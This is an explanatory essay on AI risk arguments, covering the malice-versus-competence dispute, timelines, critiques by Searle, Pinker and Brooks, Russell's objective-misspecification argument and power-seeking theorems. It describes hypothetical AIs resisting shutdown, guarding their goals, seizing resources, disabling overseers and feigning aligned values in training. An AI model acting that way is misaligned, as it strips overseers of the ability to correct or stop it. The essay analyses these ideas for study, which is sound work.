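# Malice and the century-long horizon in arguments about AI risk

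## The dispute and the terms it needs

Arguments about AI risk concern the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day seriously harm humanity or even cause its extinction. Two disagreements recur between people who take that chance seriously and people who dismiss it. The first is about motive, and whether a machine would have to want to hurt people to be dangerous or would only need to be very capable and have the wrong goal. The second is about time. Some people reason from how fast AI is improving now, some reason from where computing may stand in a hundred years, and some think the whole matter is too distant to bother with.

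Both points came up in 2015, when the physicist Stephen Hawking answered users' questions on the discussion site Reddit. Users could post questions from 27 July, according to *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything* (Darrow, 2015). Hawking, who had motor neurone disease and communicated through a computer, gathered the questions with Reddit's moderators and replied in his own time. His answers came out on 8 October, the date of CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015).

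*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints an exchange with a teacher of AI and robotics whose classes always ended up having "The Terminator Conversation", named after the films about murderous machines. The teacher told students that the media exaggerate the danger, and that the real problem with AI is the same as with any complicated code that nobody fully understands, which is that it does unexpected things in rare situations. Such software has no motives and no "evil morality", the teacher wrote, and just ruthlessly optimises a function that people wrote for it. Students objected by citing Hawking and Elon Musk, whom the press had portrayed as believers in "evil AI". The teacher asked whether the two views could be reconciled.

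Hawking agreed with the teacher about the press. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if its goals did not match people's. He asked the teacher to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill, drowning the ants even though nobody on the project hates them.

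The teacher and Hawking agree that AI lacks malice but draw nearly opposite lessons from this. The teacher took it as a reason to treat AI as an ordinary software problem, while Hawking thought malice had never been the reason to worry.

### The exchange of 2014 and 2015

The headlines the teacher's students had been reading went back to the previous year. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would be very hard to control and could take over the world to accomplish whatever goal it had. Hawking made a similar case in an article with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Musk joined in and cited Bostrom. By December the media were "buzzing" with talk of an existential threat to humanity, in the words of the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes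 about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Hawking and Musk both signed. Much of the coverage was more alarming than the letter, which was mild. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* complains about this and is especially scornful of the BBC.

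Sceptics mostly replied to the frightening version. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that everyone could relax because malevolent AI was centuries away. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Bostrom's book, argued that a machine without consciousness cannot have real malice. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that people worried about AI were projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

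The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had been warning about superintelligent machines since long before the book, answered them in January 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. The reply openly defends Bostrom, but its distinctions are useful whichever side one takes. MIRI complained that the sceptics had treated several separate beliefs as one. A person can worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, without worrying about the robot vacuum cleaners and image classifiers of 2014. They also need not believe that AGI is near or that it will be malevolent.

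Searle had read Bostrom as warning of an "impending apocalypse", but MIRI pointed out that Bostrom expected AGI later than the experts did. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their median estimates were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom thought these estimates put too little probability on late arrival, even after 2100. He and MIRI still wanted work to start early, partly because safety tends to lag behind capability. MIRI wrote that learning AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI turned out to be 250 years away.

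On malevolence, MIRI answered that Bostrom had in mind a very good planner, not an angry robot. The planner would carry out whatever its planning procedure ranks highest and end up treating people "as resources or competition". The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* also treats timing as a separate confusion, with its own heading for timeline myths, and identifies the mistake as confidence about the date.

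### Four relations between an aim and a harm

Hawking's ants were neither "resources" nor "competition". The engineers did not need the ants for anything, and the ants were not competing with the dam. So "no malice" covers at least two quite different situations, and the debate is hard to follow without names for them.

Malice, or malevolence, means wanting someone else to be harmed for its own sake. For example, a man might scratch a former colleague's car only to upset him. If the colleague doesn't care about the car, the man has gained nothing.

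Harm as a means is harm that someone causes because it helps them reach another goal. For example, a burglar locks a night watchman in a cupboard to stop him ringing the police. The burglar has nothing against the watchman and would have preferred an empty building, but he locks the man up on purpose because the burglary depends on it.

Now take a family that heats its house with a wood stove, whose smoke aggravates a neighbour's asthma. The smoke in the neighbour's lungs does nothing to warm the house. If the wind carried it off in another direction, the family would be exactly as comfortable. Harm as a side effect is harm that follows from pursuing a goal but does nothing to further it, and it remains a side effect even when the family knows perfectly well about the asthma. (Knowing about a harm and carrying on may be callous. It still differs from aiming at the harm.)

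Last, a waiter trips and spills hot soup on a customer. This is a plain accident, which happens because something did not go as the person meant it to. The stove, by contrast, was working as it should when it made the neighbour ill.

Intent means acting in order to bring about an outcome, whether as the final aim or as a step towards it. The burglar therefore intends harm just as much as the man with the scratched car in mind. Someone can reject the idea of a malicious machine and still accept that a machine might harm people intentionally, as Bostrom plainly did. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Such a machine would often have reason to gather unlimited physical resources and, if it could, "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". People who might switch it off would be among those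 threats, like the watchman in the burglar's case.

Hawking also moved in this direction elsewhere in the same Reddit session, when another user asked whether an AI would have the drive to survive that evolution gave to living things. Crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, Hawking answered that a very intelligent AI would probably come to seek survival and resources "as a step toward accomplishing whatever goal it has", and that this could cause problems for the people whose resources it took. The claim that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones is known as instrumental convergence. It is more worrying than the anthill in Hawking's famous answer, which on its own could suggest that he expected nothing worse than carelessness on a large scale.

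Whether a harm is a means or a side effect also affects how an agent responds when somebody tries to prevent it. If somebody offers the family a free filter for the chimney, they will probably fit it, since they lose nothing by it. If somebody gives the watchman a second telephone, the burglar will take that away as well. An agent that needs the harm has a reason to get around any attempt to prevent it, whether or not the agent feels any hatred.

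The same event can fall under different headings depending on whose aims one considers. In 2012 faulty code in the trading algorithms of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million before tax. MIRI uses the case to show that software can do damage without malice. From the firm's side, this was an accident. But unlike the waiter, who stumbled, the algorithms efficiently did what their code specified, and the firm's loss was a side effect. The teacher who wrote to Hawking was describing the same sort of event from the programmers' side.

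The two sides differ over misalignment, the field's term for a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. A malicious machine would normally be misaligned, but so would a machine with a harmless-sounding goal that its makers never intended. Misuse, in which people use AI for their own harmful ends, is a separate problem because the system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

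All these definitions use terms such as "pursues" or "aims at", which some philosophers, including Searle, do not accept as literal descriptions of a machine. Most of the argument does not depend on settling that question. MIRI uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue beat him whether we say, as shorthand, that its goal was to win or describe the program's operation without any words for mental states.

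### Why, and when

The last few paragraphs concern why an AI would do harm, not when. The most common way to forecast a date is trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured rate of change will continue. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for instance, reasoned from exponential growth like that of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by about 2029. The opposite approach is to give no date and argue that preparation is worthwhile whenever AGI comes.

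Forecasters also don't all mean the same thing by arrival, so two people whose dates differ by ten years may be predicting different machines. Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts AGI with "narrow" AI, which handles one limited kind of task. In the 2013 survey, a machine would qualify if it could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets a higher bar in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks.

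Motive and timing are separate questions, so a person can combine the answers in four ways, and some people hold each combination.

Hawking in 2015 combined "no malice" with "no date". A recent graduate in AI asked him whether his warnings were about current work or about preparing early for something in the distant future. The distant future, Hawking said. Researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and the student should not trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would, or would not, come within a lifetime. (Earlier that year he had said that computers would overtake humans at some point in the next hundred years, which is an outer limit more than a date.)

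Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but not out of malice. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people who build a skyscraper on the site of an ant heap are "not trying to kill the ants". Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". A central point of *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

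Yudkowsky and Soares leave open when all this will happen, though readers often take them to be predicting that it will happen soon. The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives AI companies a good chance of building superintelligence "on a timescale of years or decades". In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), the two decline to give a date, calling the timing a "hard call" and allowing that it might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow. Their view of the timing is not far from Hawking's, but they respond to the uncertainty differently. Hawking wanted research to begin because the work might take decades, while Yudkowsky and Soares want people to act soon because there may be very little further warning.

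In his January 2026 essay, Amodei says that powerful AI could be one to two years away, though it could also be "considerably further out", and he sees a very strong chance of it within the next few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this as a "strong belief" that it will arrive within a year or two, which is firmer than what he wrote. His argument from "the exponential" extrapolates a trend that he acknowledges may not continue. On motive, he says that a model might come out of training with a violent, paranoid or power-hungry personality, but he treats this as only one of several ways things could go wrong.

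| | Far off, or no date | Soon, or possibly soon |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile motives are part of the danger | Brooks, 2014: an AI would need intent and an understanding of people to be evil towards them; centuries away | Amodei, 2026: hostile dispositions are possible, among other routes to harm; perhaps one to two years, probably within a few |
| No malice needed | Hawking, 2015: competence with the wrong goals is enough; nobody knows the date | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025: indifference is enough; possibly soon, date unknown |

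Brooks and Amodei share the top row, although Brooks brings up malevolence to dismiss the danger and Amodei brings up hostile personalities as a further source of it. Brooks wrote that people should not worry about malevolent AI, and MIRI inferred that he thought only a malevolent AI could be dangerous. He did not say so explicitly, but the inference is reasonable enough because he discussed no other kind of threat from a machine.

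The two questions are also less independent in practice than they look in the grid. Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's language models, which learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, including stories about villains. That expectation is easier to hold about a machine two years away than about one a century away, whose builders may use methods nobody has thought of yet. So a person's view about when powerful AI will arrive can shape their view of what sort of machine it will be, and therefore of why it might do harm.

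## The view that danger requires malice, which machines lack

In 2014, Searle, Pinker and Brooks each told the public to stop worrying about murderous machines, partly because machines lack motives. They meant different things by this, so a reply to one of them may not answer the others. Searle thought that a computer cannot have motives at all. Pinker accepted that machines could have goals but saw no reason for those goals to include dominating anyone. Brooks thought that people might one day build a machine with intentions of its own, but probably not for centuries.

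### Searle on real motives

Searle made his argument in the *New York Review of Books*, where he reviewed *Superintelligence* together with a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In outline, it goes like this:

1. People who fear that superintelligent computers will rise up and kill everyone are afraid of a malicious motive.
2. A malicious motive is something to fear only if it is real.
3. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
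4. Computers are not conscious.
5. So computers rising up "all by themselves" are not a real danger.

Searle based his denial that computers are conscious on a distinction between things that exist whatever anyone thinks and things that depend on an observer. A sundial's shadow falls across the stone whether or not anyone is there, but it tells the time only if somebody reads it that way. Searle held that human consciousness exists independently of observers, like the shadow, while computation depends on them, like the time. COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)*, a summary on an educational website, gives his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4, a result that has no significance until a person interprets it. If Searle is right, a faster computer with a better program still only produces outputs that people interpret as thought.

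Searle thought computers could be dangerous, and found it easy to imagine somebody programming robots to kill every person they recognised. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Peter Levine interprets Searle as saying that computers have no will and so endanger people only when people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. The comparison doesn't quite support the conclusion, because things without a will can be dangerous even when nobody misuses them. Lightning can start a fire, and a reactor can melt down while its operators are doing their best to run it properly.

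The obvious objection is that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. A participant in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 online discussion, checked whether Searle had overlooked this and found that he hadn't. Searle asked why appropriate behaviour isn't enough, and answered that for many purposes it is. If a computer can fly a plane, drive a car or win at chess, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. But he thought malice was different, because imitating malice is not the same as having it.

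Searle also used chess as his example of what machines lack. He denied the common claim that Deep Blue played Kasparov and beat him in the same sense that Kasparov had beaten Anatoly Karpov. Searle argued that to play chess, Kasparov has to be conscious that he is playing, and of much else, such as that a knight is threatening his queen. Deep Blue is conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it does not literally play.

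Suppose Deep Blue's knight is attacking Kasparov's queen in their 1997 match. Kasparov has to respond to the threat even if Searle is completely right that the program does not want the queen, does not know what a queen is and is not even playing chess. If he leaves the queen where it is, the program's search will still rank the capture highly, and the IBM operator who moves the pieces will take it. To avoid losing, Kasparov has to work out which moves the program is likely to produce, and his best guess will usually be a move that is good for its side. He would have prepared for Karpov in the same way. Learning that the machine has no inner life would not give him a better move, and he would still lose the match.

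MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that crushes whatever it captures. That person would care a lot about which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, but would hardly care whether it met the definition of a chess player.

Searle had already put chess on his list of things for which behaviour is enough, so a defender might say that the chess example proves little. But the list also includes flying a plane, and a computer that needs no consciousness to fly a plane needs none to crash it. Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, made much the same point about Searle's own examples, writing that computers that drive cars are dangerous and that Google had gone to great efforts to make its self-driving cars safe.

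Hibbard also thought that Searle had things backwards in saying that inner processes matter and outward behaviour does not. That is a little unfair, since Searle was writing about the project of building an artificial brain, and a machine that only behaves as if it had a mind may well be a failure by that standard. But for the safety of people near the machine, its behaviour is what counts.

So Searle's conclusion depends on his assumption that malice is what people fear. Bostrom, whose book he was reviewing, had not said so. Bostrom defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness, and he writes in a footnote that the book makes no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. He adds in the footnote that he disagrees with Searle on this point but thinks it irrelevant to the book. MIRI notes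 that Searle's review mentions neither the definition nor the footnote.

Searle could have argued instead that a machine without consciousness will never be able to plan well enough to threaten anyone. MIRI concedes that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. But if good planning requires consciousness, any machine that planned well would be conscious, and by Searle's own standard its motives could be real. The argument would therefore be reassuring only if someone also proved that nobody can build such a machine. Searle did think that computers could never have minds, but he had also conceded that they could do several difficult things without one.

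His argument still counts against the claim that a computer literally hates people. If he is right, "hostile" can only describe a pattern in the machine's behavior, and the people who made or used the machine are to blame for what it does. His argument also matters for how people ought to treat machines. In MIRI's comparison, a hiker can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, but whether it is conscious might well affect how the hiker ought to treat it.

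### Pinker on intelligence and desire

Writing on the website Edge.org, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means of attaining a goal. On this definition the goal has to come from somewhere else, so making a machine smarter does not give it a new desire. The argument does not depend on any view about consciousness. Pinker explained the desire of many intelligent people for power over others by natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate", with despots and serial killers among the results. Machines do not have that history. He concluded that people who expect superintelligent robots to depose their masters are projecting a male human type onto intelligence in general. He found it telling that they never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

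Pinker's argument is stronger than its jokes might suggest, and Bostrom accepts much of it. Bostrom also holds that a machine's intelligence and its final goal can vary independently, so he can imagine a superintelligence devoted to calculating the decimals of pi. But if intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, it does not bring kindness either, and a machine could understand people extremely well without caring what happens to them. Pinker's premise therefore undermines the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out for itself that it should be good.

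The harder question is whether intermediate goals are as independent of intelligence, and of one another, as final goals are. Suppose one woman is training for a marathon, one man is restoring a church organ, and another man is trying to get his brother out of prison. Their final goals have nothing in common, but all three would be glad of £20,000 and would go to some trouble to stay out of hospital. Given a spare afternoon and a chance to earn some money, they would do similar things despite their unrelated final goals.

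Pinker asked why robots would want to depose their masters. MIRI grants his point about final goals but answers with instrumental convergence. On this view, a machine might remove people from control because they could interfere with its goals, just as a burglar locks up a watchman. It would not need primate circuits or a desire for power for its own sake.

The reply shows that Pinker has not ruled out the danger, but it does not show that machines will seek power. Deep Blue would have been more likely to win with more processors or against a Kasparov who had been kept awake all night. It pursued neither advantage because it searched only over chess moves. A program will seek resources as a means to its goal only if it can consider such actions and they could help it achieve that goal. Pinker could reasonably ask for evidence that real systems plan in this way.

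MIRI also appeals to biology, but this part of its reply is weaker. It observes that invasive species drive competitors to extinction without hating them, and that nature is "red in tooth and claw" because it is inhuman, not because it is male. But invasive species, like despots, are products of natural selection, and Pinker's point was that machines are not. MIRI partly concedes this when it says that nobody should expect a machine's decisions to resemble an animal's, and that the comparison is mainly meant to weaken the habit of picturing machines as people.

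Pinker and his critics agree that it is a mistake to project human psychology onto machines, and his warning against it still holds. Someone who expects a machine to resent its makers, or to feel humiliated by taking orders, needs to explain where those feelings would come from. The same applies to Pinker's female AI, which is also a human type, though a nicer one. But his explanation of human aggression may not cover every machine. He wrote before today's language models, which have no primate ancestors but learn from human writing and may pick up human motives from it.

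Pinker's view was common among people who worked on brains and minds. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015) quotes Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Palm Computing who later built software modelled on the neocortex. Hawkins said that this technology would not lead to self-replicating robots with "uncontrollable intentions" and that there was no existential threat. He was speaking of the coming decades, and he added that people could easily change direction. That is a separate reason for calm, and it holds only as long as the machines do nothing to stop them. A machine with a reason to avoid being altered might try to stop them even if it had no wish to dominate anyone.

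### Brooks on the missing parts

Brooks came to the subject as an engineer. His company iRobot made the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, and his Robohub article is mostly about what such machines are missing. The argument can be put like this:

1. To be evil towards people, a machine would need intentions of its own and an understanding of human goals, motives and behaviour.
2. To succeed at it, the machine would also need a direct understanding of the world, and hands or tools good enough to beat people who were trying to stop it.
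3. Advances in machine learning bring none of this, and neither does faster hardware.
4. Each missing part calls for discoveries harder than those robotics has recently made, so malevolent AI is most likely centuries away.
5. Worrying about it now is therefore a waste of time.

Brooks supported this with details from his own work. A program that has learned to pick out cats in videos does not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It has no goals and cannot explain how it knows what it knows. The Roomba, which he thought had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world, circles over a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in its suction system dies down. But it has no idea that the dirt has anything to do with people, or that people exist. It treats a person in its path like any other obstacle.

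This was accurate in 2014, and much of the press coverage that annoyed Brooks had ignored it. The argument is weak where he extends this to "the next few hundred years". Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI as evidence that "no one knows, they just guess", then told everybody to relax. In a comment that MIRI quotes, Kaj Sotala, one of the study's two researchers, found it curious that Brooks could say nobody knew the date and, in the next paragraph, be so confident that it was too distant to matter. Sotala took his results to mean that human-level AI might come soon or might take a long time, and that people should not be too confident in either direction.

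Brooks had a second reason for his confidence, which Sotala's comment does not address. He based his estimate on the problems still unsolved, and thought his experience in robotics gave him a sense of how long such problems take. He compared AI to flight, where people built winged machines for more than a hundred years before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird, which took new mathematics as well as faster computers. MIRI also uses flight in its reply. Someone in 1850 who looked back on the failed attempts had good reason to doubt that people would fly within sixty years, but no good reason to be sure that flight was centuries away. To tell fifty years from five hundred, that person would have needed a good theory of flight, and anyone with such a theory would have been close to building an aeroplane. A list of unsolved problems shows that AI is unfinished, but it is a poor guide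 to when those problems will be solved. Brooks himself called the timescale of AI "a completely open question".

The Roomba example also supports Brooks's conclusion less well than it seems. He was surely right that a machine that does not know people exist cannot be evil towards them, but a Roomba is harmless because it is small and slow. A bulldozer that did not distinguish people from other obstacles would be dangerous. A machine has to understand people to bear them malice or to outwit them, but it can hurt them without that understanding.

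### Where Brooks stands now

By 2017 Brooks no longer treated malevolence as the only danger worth answering. In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, he distinguishes machines with "misaligned values", which are superhumanly good at their tasks but do not share human values, from machines that actively dislike people (Brooks, 2017). He rejects both ideas and calls the second "even wronger" than the first.

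His argument against misaligned machines no longer mentions malice. He takes the stock example of a program whose only goal is to make paper clips and which converts everything in reach into them. He says no such program could exist, because a machine clever enough to subvert human society to pursue a goal people had given it would also understand the trouble it was causing them.

The machine probably would understand how people feel, but Brooks also needs it to act on that understanding, and he does not say why it would. A family can know about a neighbour's asthma and still light its wood stove. More charitably, he may mean that a machine with such a good grasp of people would also understand what they meant by the instruction, and would know that nobody wanted that many paper clips. That is plausible, but whether the machine would do what they meant depends on how its makers built and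 trained it. Cleverness alone does not settle that, by the same reasoning that Pinker used about goals.

Two other points in the essay hold up better. When Brooks doubts the danger, people tell him that he does not appreciate how powerful the AI will be. He answers that this is not an argument, because nobody knows how to build such a machine, so nobody knows its limits, and it is easy to credit it with whatever powers a story needs. He also points out that people lived and worked with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them, even though horses are much stronger than people and have desires of their own. The first point is fair, and anyone who argues from capability should have to say which capabilities they mean. The comparison with horses is less convincing, because horses have never been better than people at making plans.

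Since then, Brooks has argued mainly from what machines cannot do and how slowly technology spreads. He told Martin Ford in an interview that he did not fear superintelligence arriving soon because nobody had anything nearly as good as an insect. In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* (2025) he was astonished at how well language models generate language, and thought few people would have believed it possible ten years earlier. A chatbot can now explain why a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander. Brooks replies that these models have learned to generalise language but not necessarily its meaning, and that they "don't know what's true". This may be right, but it faces the same difficulty as Searle's account of chess. A system that can predict what people will do and say has much of what Brooks once thought a malevolent machine would need to outwit them, whether or not it understands them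 in his sense.

Brooks still holds the old premise that machines lack any real awareness of people. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he still expects no robot before 2050 to have any real idea of its own existence, or a six-year-old's understanding that other people exist. He expects no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Both forecasts come from tables of dated predictions that he made in 2018 and has checked against events ever since, alongside others about electric car sales and a colony on Mars. But he does not use them there to argue that AI is safe.

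Brooks's essay of the following month, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, does not discuss machine motives. It argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of hype, large-scale deployment and economic change. New ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, software typically takes another twenty or more to spread, and reshaping the world's economy takes over fifty years of deployment at scale. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that everyone in his earlier examples had also thought their time was different. This is a serious argument against expecting AI to transform the economy within a few years. It applies less to accidents or attacks, because a single system can do harm long before most businesses have adopted it.

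Brooks also now describes language models as needing restraint. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that ChatGPT once gave him detailed programming instructions with plausible names for functions that did not exist, and apologised when he asked for the documentation. Lawyers have had the same trouble with invented precedents. Brooks writes that companies cannot simply release these models as they come out of training, and predicts that over the next ten years developers will surround them with mechanisms "to keep them boxed in". Without those mechanisms, he expects deployments that are annoying, stupid or dangerous.

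The dangers he has in mind are mostly false statements that people act on, rather than Bostrom's superintelligence. Still, he accepts that a machine can be dangerous without wishing anyone harm. He and Bostrom now disagree mainly about how capable such machines will become, and how soon.

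## The argument that capability without malice is enough

In November 2014 Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in intelligent machines to a religion. He expected "mass incompetence" from AI rather than Skynet, the murderous computer network of the Terminator films. Brooks, Pinker and Stuart Russell joined the discussion. Russell wrote that his main concern was not "spooky emergent consciousness" but a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. He measured a decision's quality by how well its expected results score on an objective, which people would presumably have written.

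The core of Russell's comment, which MIRI quotes, combines two ideas. One is that people find it very hard to pin down everything they value. The other is instrumental convergence, which Omohundro described in 2008 and Bostrom developed in 2012. With the steps that Russell left implicit, the argument goes like this:

1. People build a machine that is very good at finding actions that score well on some objective.
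2. The objective leaves out something that people value.
3. A good planner gives up whatever the objective leaves out if doing so raises the score even slightly.
4. Under almost any objective, the machine will score better if it keeps running and has more resources, so a good planner will usually try to secure both.
5. People need many of the same resources, and they may want to switch the machine off or change its objective.
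6. So a sufficiently capable machine with a faulty objective will harm people, either as a side effect of pursuing its objective or as a means to it.

No step in the argument involves hatred. In their 2016 article *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell wrote that the danger "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They worried that people would set a goal for an optimiser more intelligent than themselves, fail to predict what it would do and be unable to undo the results. Capability alone is not enough, because the argument also depends on the objective being wrong.

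### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Russell put the third step mathematically. Suppose the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective on only *k* of them. A system that optimises the objective will often push the other variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

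For example, suppose a program draws up the weekly rota for a care home. The staff have 100 hours to divide between cleaning and keeping the residents company, and the program's objective counts only cleanliness. Here *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. The cleanliness score is 10 times the square root of the cleaning hours, so each extra hour helps a little less than the one before. The residents value company by the same formula, and care about company and cleanliness equally.

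| Hours of cleaning | Hours of company | Program's score | Value to the residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 77.5 | 140.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 94.9 | 126.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The program's best rota includes no company. Cutting the last hour of company adds half a point of cleanliness but removes something worth 10 points to the residents. The program makes this trade without malice, because conversation isn't counted in the total it maximizes. The residents' loneliness is a side effect, since it does nothing to make the floors cleaner.

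The table also shows why capability matters. A weak program that starts from an even split and can move only ten hours will stop at 60 and 40, and the residents lose less than one point. If a stronger program has the same objective, they lose more than 41 points.

The program can also push a variable to the other extreme. If stronger bleach cleans slightly better, it will order the strongest it can get, even if the fumes damage people's lungs.

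Russell wrote "often", and there are exceptions. If 70 hours of cleaning make the home as clean as it can be, taking the other 30 would not make it any cleaner. If lonely residents spill more food, the program will schedule some company because that keeps the floors cleaner. The manager could also require at least 30 hours of company. The program would then schedule exactly 30, and the next problem would be anything the rule left out, such as whether staff talk to residents during those hours. Somebody might eventually get the rules right for a care home, but Russell doubts that anyone could do so for everything people value.

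In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) suggests replacing the "standard model" of AI, in which machines are given a fixed objective, with machines that are uncertain about the true objective. A rota program of that kind might take the existing hours of company as a hint that they matter, and ask the manager before cutting them.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that leaving out a value is still the most likely mistake. She argues that people who write down human values from memory may forget one, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but programs that learn faces from photographs hardly ever produce one without a nose. If machines learn human values from plenty of examples, their errors may be similarly small. People's values differ, so a machine whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than a stranger in charge. Nobody knows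 how closely a machine's values must match human ones, but the match does not have to be perfect.

This is a good reason not to treat the care home as a model of every AI system. It is less reassuring when developers train a system against a simple score, such as whether software passes its tests, because the score can still omit most of what they want. Grace also allows for a worse possibility, that training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the right values. Its real values could be almost anything.

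### What Knight Capital does and does not show

Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because its trading software kept running while doing something its programmers had not intended. The software did not plan, look for new ways to reach a goal, try to gain access to anything beyond the trades its code specified, or do anything to stop the firm's staff from correcting it. The case therefore supports the claim that a faulty specification can do damage very quickly, but it is not evidence that machines will seek resources or resist being switched off. The teacher who wrote to Hawking, and who thought of AI as ordinary complicated code, could accept everything about the case and still hold that view.

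### Why different objectives might call for the same steps

The rest of the argument depends on instrumental convergence. Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed several intermediate goals that would help almost any agent. Survival is the most obvious, since a machine built to fetch coffee cannot do so if it no longer exists. Another is keeping the same final goal. If somebody reprograms a paper-clip maker to minimise the number of paper clips, there will probably be fewer of them, so the machine should prevent the change according to its present objective. The usual list also includes acquiring resources and information, reasoning better and keeping options open.

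Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that sufficiently strategic and intelligent planners will by default have reasons to gain and keep power. He expects this to bring them into conflict with people who do not want them to succeed.

Agents can come into conflict this way even if their final goals are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes could satisfy them both. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, they have a reason to fight over it.

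In this part of the argument, the machine would do harm as a means to its goal, such as by taking a power station from the people who depend on it or disabling the person who can switch the machine off. Like the burglar with the watchman, the machine would have a reason to get around attempts to stop it, so this harm is harder to prevent than the loneliness in the care home.

### What the theorems prove

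*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states this idea mathematically. It models a simplified world with a finite number of states and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The paper works out which actions would be optimal under most reward functions, without assuming that the agent wants to survive.

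In a simple example, a robot at a junction can go left to a switch that turns it off permanently, or right to three rooms, where it can stay forever in whichever one it chooses. The robot maximises its average reward over the long run, so all that matters is where it ends up. Four rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms, one to each, in 24 ways. The off state gets the 9 in six of these and a room gets it in the other 18, so in three-quarters of the cases the robot's best plan is to avoid the switch.

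The particular numbers do not matter. Whenever being off is the best outcome, swapping its reward with any room's makes that room the best outcome instead. With a thousand rooms, being off would be best only about one time in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

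"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3. An agent with more options usually has more power in this sense.

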